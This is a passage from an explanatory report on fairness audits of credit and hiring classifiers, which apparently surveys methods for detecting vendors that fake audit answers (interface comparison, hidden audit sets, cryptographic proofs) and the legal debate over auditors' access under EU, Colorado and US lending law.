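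A vendor can bring a gap within the tolerance by altering a few answers. The minimum number is the gap's excess over the tolerance multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, two changed answers can hide an excess of 1 percentage point. Sampling error is about 10 points with groups this small, so two answers matter only if the vendor is already close to the tolerance. But hiding 10 points takes only 20 answers, or 5% of the audit set.

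Suppose the auditor knows independently how the classifier really answers k of the queries. The chance of catching at least one change is then

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of queries, m is the number of changed answers, and q is the chance that the vendor cannot tell a known query from the rest. With n = 400, m = 2, k = 20 and q = 1, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With 20 changed answers it rises to 64%. To have a 95% chance of catching just two changes, the auditor would need to know about 310 of the 400 answers in advance, and an auditor who knew that many would hardly need the audit.

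### Comparing answers with real outcomes

One way to check the vendor's answers is to compare them with what happened to real people. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that the auditor privately collect cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay. The auditor sends these cases to the classifier, calculates the approval gap from the answers, and counts how many answers disagree with the outcomes. If the count is higher than a good model for the task would produce, the auditor treats the answers as suspect, because changing answers to close a gap usually makes them less accurate.

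The auditor must keep the reference data private, which rules out public benchmarks such as Adult. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a vendor that knows the auditor's standard of plausibility can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The method also depends on an honest vendor's model being accurate enough to pass, and on the two groups having different outcomes in the reference data. If their outcomes are the same, the check cannot detect the kind of deception that the theory considers.

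In experiments on census employment records and photographs of celebrities, a vendor could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points before its error count looked unusual. As the researchers increased the audit from 100 queries to 5,000, the gap that a vendor could hide shrank towards zero when the task was to recognise smiles. In the other cases shown, a vendor could still hide part of the gap however many queries the auditor sent.

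The difference comes from how predictable the outcome is. Honest models' predictions in these experiments differed from the recorded outcomes in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. In an audit of 400 people, that is 40 to 80 errors, which makes 20 changed answers hard to notice, especially since some of the changes will happen to be correct. Loan repayment is also hard to predict, and a lender's auditor would have incomplete reference data because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

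If the auditor submits the cases as raw applications, the answers reflect the vendor's data engineering, but the auditor cannot tell from the error count whether errors come from that engineering or from dishonesty. An honest vendor that discards useful detail when preparing data may look suspicious. The count also provides no information about people whom the vendor removed from its records.

### Comparing the audit interface with the public one

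A vendor that builds a special interface for auditors often has an ordinary one for everyone else. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compare the two. The revised version mentions that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

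First, the vendor sets up the audit interface, the auditor sends queries, and the vendor answers them, truthfully or not. The auditor records the answers and calculates the impact ratio. The auditor then collects some answers through the public interface, works out which audit record each should match, and counts the mismatches. Finally, the auditor runs separate tests on the impact ratio and the mismatches, because open and concealed discrimination may call for different legal responses.

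Matching records can be difficult when the audit interface and the public portal take different inputs. A hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for sex, for example, while its portal accepts only a CV. The auditor then has to guess sex from the first name, and a simple rule based on the last letter is right for 94.2% of people in the researchers' data. At that error rate, even an honest vendor would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. If the auditor accuses the vendor only when there are more than 12, the risk of a false accusation stays below 5%.

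The researchers tested this on the Adult data with a model whose impact ratio for women was 0.24. They simulated an audit interface that altered just enough answers to pass the four-fifths rule. With 127 of 750 queries used for comparisons, the auditor detected the deception 70% of the time. Their formula gives a detection rate close to 100% for the same settings, probably because it applies the alteration rate to every comparison, while the simulated vendor altered answers for only some applicants.

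Detection reached 100% with about 340 comparisons, but the paper's margin of error on the impact ratio at that setting was 57.2%. An auditor with a fixed budget can therefore be sure that the answers are false but learn little about how unfair the classifier is.

The test works only if two conditions hold. First, the auditor must estimate the matching rule's accuracy from outside data, such as a census. A vendor that supplies this figure can choose a value that makes the test detect deception no more often than it raises false alarms. Second, the vendor must be unable to recognise the auditor on the public interface, since otherwise it could give the same false answers through both sources.

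Of the methods that use only queries, this one covers data engineering best, because an application sent through the public form goes through every step that a real one does. But a mismatch does not prove deception. For example, the working system might use exact ages while the audit interface accepts only three age ranges. In Patel's experiment, the coarsest age ranges changed 7 of 120 decisions. At that rate, an honest vendor would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons and could fail the test. An auditor who finds mismatches should therefore ask how each interface prepares its inputs before accusing the vendor.

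### Hiding the audit set in a larger one

In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues instead keep the vendor from knowing which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the vendor first agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. The vendor runs its classifier on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits the vendor to the table's contents without revealing them. The auditor then draws 400 of the applications at random and retrieves only the answers for those.

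The auditor retrieves each answer using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the vendor which entry the auditor reads. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the wanted entry and a 0 everywhere else. The vendor multiplies its table by this list without decrypting the list and returns the result, which the auditor decrypts to get the answer. The digest lets the auditor check that the vendor used the original table.

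The method adds little overhead and does not require the vendor to change its model. Each retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table, which could hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a vendor would have to change to hide half of its gap, and how likely an auditor who independently knew 50 of the correct answers would be to notice. They assumed that the vendor could identify one in five of the queries whose answers the auditor knew.

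| Data and protected feature | True gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 14.8 points | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, sex | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

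Hiding the audit set multiplies the number of changed answers by about four, but only part of that increase helps the auditor. The number doubles simply because the candidate sets were twice as large as the audit sets. The rest of the increase, which does help the auditor, comes from the vendor allowing for an unlucky draw when it cannot see the audit set. In every row, the figure for a hidden audit set is roughly the number of changes needed to remove the whole gap instead of half. If the vendor accepted an even chance of passing, it would change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the improvement in detection would mostly disappear.

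The vendor also knows the candidate set, so all 2,000 answers could differ from those real customers get. The auditor therefore still needs some known answers. Godinot and colleagues discuss a stronger version in which the vendor's model runs directly on encrypted queries, with no shared list. This version would be much slower and would often require changes to the model.

Whether this method covers data engineering depends on who supplies the candidate set. If it comes from the vendor's pre-processed data, applicants whom the vendor removed in cleaning are missing from it and from every audit set drawn from it. The digest fixes the answers for the prepared rows but not the process that turned applications into those rows. An auditor who proposes raw applications, or asks the vendor to add the missing kinds of applicant, can partly avoid this problem.

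### Pooling the evidence of several auditors

A vendor may find it harder to recognise queries that arrive from many hospitals, employers or civil-society groups, each with its own records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes how such organisations could audit a language model used as a classifier without sharing their records. In each round, every auditor sends the model a few hundred queries and shares only four running totals, the number of people queried and the number who received a favourable decision for each of two groups. The auditors add up these totals to calculate the gap between the groups across all the records.

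The danger is that some auditors may secretly work for the vendor and invent their totals. An honest auditor with unusual records can look just as odd as a dishonest one, so comparing auditors with each other is unreliable. Biswas and colleagues compare each auditor's new figures with that auditor's own past figures. They give each new contribution a weight of

1/(1 + S)²

where S is the largest deviation from the auditor's own record, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8. A deviation of 1 reduces the weight to a quarter, and a deviation of 8 reduces it to 1/81. An honest auditor draws at random from the same records each time and stays fairly consistent, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to offset everyone else's.

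The test of the method used models that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors, between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, and a tolerance of 5 points. The dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass in 97% of runs without the weights and 3% with them. With the weights, models with gaps of 27 and 15 points never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The failures all came from a model with a gap of 6.3 points, which was close enough to the tolerance for a small shift to change the verdict.

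All of this protects against dishonest auditors but not against a dishonest vendor. Biswas and colleagues assume that the vendor cannot tell audit queries from ordinary ones and so answers both the same way. This assumption is more plausible for the vendor of a public language model than for a lender that has agreed to an audit.

Pooling helps auditors with one part of data engineering, choosing whom to include, because their combined records may cover groups that none of them could cover alone. They still have to agree on definitions, since totals for "under 50" and "under 40" cannot be added together. The shared totals also don't show what happens to an input between the interface and the model.

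### Proving which model gave the answers

Cryptographic proofs can replace some of this investigation. The vendor first makes a commitment to a file, such as its model, which hides the contents but prevents the vendor from changing them later. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the auditor that a statement about the file is true without revealing anything else about it. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) proposed an early scheme in which a regulator tests and certifies a model, and clients can then check that their answers come from the certified model.

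*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends the check to the answers that clients have already received. In the first of its three phases, the vendor commits to its model and a test dataset, and proves that the demographic parity gap on that dataset is within the tolerance. In the second, clients use the service. Each client signs the query, the vendor signs the answer, and the client sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of both, from which the auditor cannot recover the contents.

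The audit itself is the third phase. The vendor commits to its full log of queries and answers and proves that the gap across the log is within the tolerance. The auditor then picks ν queries at random from each group. For each one, the vendor has to prove that the certified model gave the logged answer and that the log matches the client's fingerprint. If cheating has shifted the gap by ε, the auditor catches it with a probability of at least

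1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 1,000 queries from each group, a shift of 1 percentage point has at most a 0.7% chance of going undetected. With 3,800 from each group, the chance is about 5 in a billion. The auditor does not need to know any answers in advance, because the proof shows whether each one is right. The same check also detects whether the model has changed since certification.

The protocol took clients about a quarter of a second per query. Checking 7,600 queries to a logistic regression model took about 83 minutes on a laptop. Franzese and colleagues estimate just under 10 seconds per query for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters. The main difficulty is therefore getting the vendor to run the protocol and every client to use software that sends fingerprints to the auditor.

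The method would need changes to suit a US lender. It needs each person's protected attribute in the query, and lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't have data on race. As published, it also closes the gap by giving each group its own approval threshold, which would conflict with the CFPB's interpretations if the groups were defined by race or sex.

*FairProof* (2024) gives each customer a certificate of how fair the model is at that customer's data point, and guarantees that everyone gets the same model. *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness measure from the model's parameters and aggregate information about its inputs, without using a particular dataset. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. If the vendor calculates the aggregates from its own prepared data, the proof depends on how the vendor prepared that data.

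### A true proof about the wrong applicants

The lender described earlier refuses every incomplete file before its classifier runs, so approval rates are equal among complete files but differ by 13 points across all applications. If the fingerprints cover only the rows that reach the classifier, the lender could correctly prove that the certified model gave every answer and that the gap among those rows was zero. The proof would leave out the 170 people whom the lender refused without scoring.

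Franzese and colleagues let the vendor choose the test dataset in the first phase, and rely on the later audit of real queries to catch an unrepresentative choice. The audit can catch this only if the log includes everyone who applied. They also assume that clients do not falsify their inputs, and rely on legal penalties to enforce this. The vendor's proof has to start from the raw form if the client signs that form, but it starts after all of the data engineering if the vendor's software first turns the form into an encoded row and signs the row.

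Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, identify data preparation as the first gap in existing verification systems. Preparation involves choosing records from the raw data and transforming them into the form the model accepts. They found only a few proofs for these steps. One system covers two mathematical transformations used to compress data, and another covers filtering, sorting, aggregating and joining tables. *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning* (2025) offers a way to check whether someone who trained a model on sensitive data prepared the data as claimed. According to the paper, improper preparation is hard to detect because every dataset needs its own preparation.

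Proving where data came from is not enough either. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a language model was trained on an authorised dataset, regardless of how the training was done. An auditor would learn that the vendor used that dataset, but not which people its compilers had left out.

Balan and colleagues propose a chain of proofs. At each step, the vendor verifies the sealed output of the previous step, carries out the next operation, seals the result, and proves that it did all this correctly. In the lender's case, the first seal would cover all 1,000 applications. The next proof would show that removing incomplete files left 480 people in group A and 350 in group B. Another would show that the lender had replaced exact ages with "under 50" or "50 and above". The last would link the encoded rows to the certified model and its decisions. If the chain also disclosed the counts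 by group, the auditor could calculate the 13-point gap without reading any applications.

When Balan and colleagues wrote, nobody had built such a chain of proofs from start to finish. Proofs of training and proofs of individual answers often use incompatible techniques, and a proof that a model was trained honestly does not show that the same model is answering customers. Many of the proofs also reveal the model's general design, though not its learned weights. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue a certificate.

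Even a complete chain would prove only that the vendor followed its declared steps. The auditor would still have to judge whether refusing incomplete files was reasonable. The chain would also miss any application that the lender never sealed. Applicants could let the auditor detect these omissions by sending the auditor a fingerprint of the form when they submit it.

A lender could adopt a simpler version without zero-knowledge proofs by committing to each raw application when it arrives and to each final decision. The auditor would later choose 400 applications at random, have the lender open the commitments for them, and rerun the declared steps by hand. This would expose those applicants' details to the auditor, but it would test the data engineering as well as the model.

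## The dispute over access and what the law grants

An auditor who wants to read a lender's raw applications or rerun its data preparation needs the lender's consent or a legal right to do so. Researchers and working auditors disagree about how much of this access a good audit requires. Part of the disagreement is about words, because they use "black-box" for different kinds of audit.

### Three positions

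*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives five reasons why queries alone are too weak. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They cannot study parts of the system separately, such as a filter that runs before the model. Their results depend on how they design the inputs, and a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. Explanations derived from queries are often unreliable. Finally, a failure found by querying gives few clues about how to fix it.

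Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors see the model's weights and the intermediate values it calculates for each input, and train the model further. What they call outside-the-box access covers records of how the developer built and used the system, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

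Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, rejects all five reasons in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get, so she sees how the system treated actual people and does not guess at inputs. Private clients provide the data, and regulators can insist on it. She agrees that a black-box audit does not locate or repair the fault, but says an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who also did the repairs would have a reason to find problems. She does not mind what a system's reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and she considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

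Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum and ask what each further kind of access could prove. Training data can suggest a problem, for instance if one group hardly appears in it. The training procedure shows the developer's objective. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had read the objective earlier might have made the company justify the weighting. The model's "skeleton", meaning its type and how its components connect, could show that a hiring system first sorts applicants by job category and then scores each category differently. But none of these determines how the finished model behaves.

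Cen and Alur also write that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because a vendor that recognises the auditor can give false answers. They themselves list manipulation among the remaining problems.

### Different meanings of "black-box"

Casper and colleagues use "black-box" for an auditor who designs inputs and studies the outputs. O'Neil uses it to mean that she does not look inside the model, but she may have a complete record of the people it assessed, sometimes because a regulator forced the company to produce it. Casper and colleagues would probably class such a record as outside-the-box access, so O'Neil's audits already use some of the access that they say auditors need. Cen and Alur's definition covers both uses, because it includes observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to applicants.

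Definitions of "white-box" access also vary. Cen and Alur include source code, while Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access, along with documents and data. The auditors who read pymetrics' code therefore had white-box access by the first definition and mostly outside-the-box access by the second.

The remaining disagreement is about what an audit is for. O'Neil wants to know whether a system harms people. Casper and colleagues also want to know why, and whether the developer acted responsibly. Sometimes the law determines which of these questions an auditor has to answer. A US disparate-impact case, for example, can require a search for a fairer model, which an auditor cannot carry out with queries alone.

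Legality can also depend on how a model reaches its decisions. A lender that used sex as a variable to equalise approval rates could pass every outcome test O'Neil might run and still conflict with the CFPB's interpretations. If the interface has a field for sex, an auditor would not need the weights to discover this, because paired applications that differ only in that field would reveal it.

### The positions applied to one lender

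The lender in the earlier example refuses 170 incomplete files before its classifier runs, which creates a 13-point gap in approval rates that does not appear among the complete files. Suppose the vendor's copy of the data also replaces exact ages with two ranges, while the working model uses exact ages.

| What the auditor has | Evidence about the incomplete files | Evidence about the ages |
|---|---|---|
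| Queries using encoded rows | None | Whether the model separates, say, 24 from 26, if the interface accepts exact ages |
| Model weights | None | Whether the model separates exact ages |
| Code for data preparation | The rule, but not how many people it affects | The boundaries of the ranges |
| History of scored rows | None | Only the form of age that the vendor kept |
| Every application received, with the final decision | The 13-point gap | Exact ages |

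Access to the model's internals adds little here. In their summary of auditing techniques, Casper and colleagues list evaluations of data as impossible with white-box access alone. Many of their arguments for access to internals are based on image and language models, where auditors use the weights to search for inputs that make the system fail, or train the model further to bring out abilities its developer tried to suppress. These methods matter much less for a credit model with 20 columns of input.

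Access to a model's internals could still help auditors find proxies that form inside it, which the Upstart monitor could not inspect. Casper and colleagues describe a comparable test for whether language models pander to their users' politics. If no second model can predict from the first one's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of example conversations. An auditor could use the same kind of test to check whether a lender's neural network has formed a stand-in for race. It would be reassuring if no second model could predict race, but a successful prediction would be hard to interpret, because the network might carry information about race, perhaps through income, without giving that information any weight beyond what it gives income itself.

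O'Neil's approach finds the 13-point gap if the history begins with the applications received. If the history begins with the rows the classifier scored, she would calculate an impact ratio of 1. A regulator that demands "all the data" should therefore specify that this includes people the lender refused before scoring.

Cen and Alur doubt that a bias audit under New York's Local Law 144 needs anything stronger than black-box access, but they similarly require that the auditor know the distribution of applicants. This lender's copy gives the wrong distribution. The auditor could correct the approval rates with the number of applicants and refusals in each group, which is far less information than the lender's source code.

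O'Neil cites the treatment of Black patients by Optum, a health company, as the kind of harm an auditor should find. In the health-score case discussed earlier, the decisive evidence came from patients' medical records, which supports her preference for evidence about people over evidence about algorithms. But a vendor's records of past scores and costs would not have been enough.

### Who has to prove compliance

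How much access a vendor offers also depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, either that the classifier complies or that it does not. The earlier audit of 200 people per group found a gap of 8 points, plus or minus 10, against a tolerance of 5. If the law presumes compliance, the lender passes because the auditor has not shown that the gap exceeds 5 points. If the law presumes non-compliance, the lender fails on the same data because it has not shown that the gap is within 5 points.

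If an auditor presumes compliance, a lender can only make its position worse by releasing more records. If the auditor presumes noncompliance, a lender with approval rates of 50% and 48% for two groups would fail with 200 people per group but pass with 2,100, at a 5% risk of error, so it would want to release more. Local Law 144 does not state a presumption. Cen and Alur argue that if auditors presume compliance, the law encourages employers to release as little history as possible.

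Reversing the presumption would not solve the problem of prepared data, because the lender could supply thousands of complete files and pass easily. The lender would also have to prove that the records included everyone who applied.

### Why vendors refuse

Vendors' usual reasons for refusing access are trade secrets, privacy and security. According to Cen and Alur, the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Raw loan applications contain personal details that applicants gave to a lender, not an auditor. A leak could also make a model easier to misuse, although this is a bigger concern for a powerful language model than for a credit-scoring model. Some laws protect these interests directly. The risk-assessment section of California's privacy statute, for example, expressly does not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

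Vendors may also not want outsiders to find problems. Casper and colleagues say that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. They report that Google, when lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

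### Supervised access and remote computation

One compromise is to let the auditor see the material only on the vendor's premises. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how the US government does this with sensitive statistics. An approved researcher enters a secure building without electronic devices, writes an analysis on a computer there, and leaves without the results. An employee then reviews the project, runs the code and sends the researcher the output. Casper and colleagues cite another example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

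On-site work is expensive to repeat. A vendor could instead offer an online interface where the auditor chooses from a fixed list of questions, such as what the approval rate is for each group. But the auditor could not ask about blank fields unless the list included a question about them.

OpenMined, which develops software for remote audits, proposes a more flexible system. The lender puts its real applications on a server and gives the auditor fake ones with the same structure. The auditor writes code using the fake records and submits it. The lender reads the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real records, and only the answer leaves the server.

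For this lender, the code would need to return only the number of applications, complete files and approvals in each of the two groups. The auditor could calculate the gap from those six numbers.

The arrangement protects the lender better than it protects the auditor. The lender can reject a question whose answer would embarrass it, so a third party should settle disputes. Casper and colleagues recommend such a process for vendors' complaints about auditors' requests, and it could also handle auditors' complaints about refusals. The lender also chooses which records to load, and could leave out the 170 incomplete files unless cryptographic proofs or an independent count of applications prevented it. If the fake records have no blank fields, an auditor may not think to count blanks in the real ones. Answers can also breach privacy, since an approval rate for a group of one discloses that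 person's result.

OpenMined also describes a way to combine data from organisations that do not trust one another. It uses a secure enclave, a computer chip that holds a secret key and can prove which program it is running. A lender could send the enclave encrypted decisions, and another organisation could send encrypted records of the same people's race. The enclave would match the two and release only approval rates by race. This could help audit lenders that hold no data on race, but both organisations would have to trust the chip and be able to match their records.

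Casper and colleagues would also give auditors legal duties like those of financial auditors, including confidentiality clauses, training and rules against conflicts of interest. They argue that auditors under these duties could pose no greater risk of leaks than a developer's own employees, some of whom leave to work for competitors.

### What EU authorities may demand

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and employment among the high-risk uses. The Act calls the vendor the provider and the organisation that uses the system the deployer. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. For a bank's credit model, the enforcing authority is normally the one that already supervises the bank, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*.

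The table summarises who may demand what from the provider of a high-risk system.

| Who | What they may demand | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data | Relevant and limited to what its task requires |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | A reasoned request, a need for the code to assess compliance, and other checks that it has exhausted or found insufficient |
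| Public body that protects fundamental rights | Documentation, through the market surveillance authority | Necessary for its mandate |
| Public body that protects fundamental rights | A technical test, organised by the market surveillance authority | A reasoned request, if the documentation is insufficient |
| Auditor hired by the provider, or a journalist | Nothing under these provisions | Access depends on the provider's consent |

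The right to a technical test is in Article 77(3), which ai-act-law.eu reproduces. Authorities and rights bodies must keep what they obtain confidential.

Under Article 74, an authority gets access to data and documentation, remotely where appropriate, before it can ask for code. This order suits an audit of data engineering. But the right covers data sets "used for the development" of the system, so it may not cover records that the vendor discarded before building those data sets, and it does not obviously cover data on people who applied after the system went into use. For the lender's 170 incomplete files, the authority might need its general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation, which Article 74 leaves in place.

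Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, notified bodies, the outside organisations designated to check products before sale, can get full access to the development data where their task requires it. However, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk use that involves notified bodies, so a credit or hiring classifier does not need their approval.

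The same regulation lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises. These include many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, which could include a hiring tool from a large AI company. The AI Office can order such a company to give access and explanations, and can enter its premises and copy records. National financial supervisors generally still oversee banks' credit models.

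An auditor hired by the vendor may be unable to see data on race even if the vendor is willing to share it. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but only if no other party can access it. The auditor would then need the vendor to calculate the rates. Remote computation might meet the condition, although regulators or courts would have to decide whether running an outsider's code counts as access.

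The 2026 amendment also postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the access rights in the table will have little practical effect on credit and hiring classifiers before then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Lenders retrain their models often, so whether existing credit models stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

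### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

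Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It drops the annual impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must still keep records and make disclosures. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

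Colorado's rewritten AI law gives people who receive an unfavourable decision the right to an explanation, to correct their data and to meaningful human review. It also removes conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, so it covers more lenders, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). An applicant refused over a blank field might learn the reason and correct the file, if the law treats that refusal as an automated decision. But the applicant could not tell from that explanation whether refusing people over blank fields affects one group far more than another. The attorney general might be able to find that out from company records, while an outside auditor would still depend on the lender.

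### Disparate impact and evidence of intent

Federal lending policy has moved away from the outcomes that auditors can measure most easily. The CFPB presents its April 2026 rule on disparate impact as a clarification of what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree.

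The CFPB changed its practice before the rule took effect in July. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, it said that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). This makes development records more important. A 13-point gap would not show that the lender refused incomplete files to exclude group B, but an email from the person who chose the rule might. The CFPB can seek such emails from lenders it supervises, but an auditor with only query access cannot.

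Approval rates still matter under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to let an auditor count every applicant, including those it rejected before scoring.
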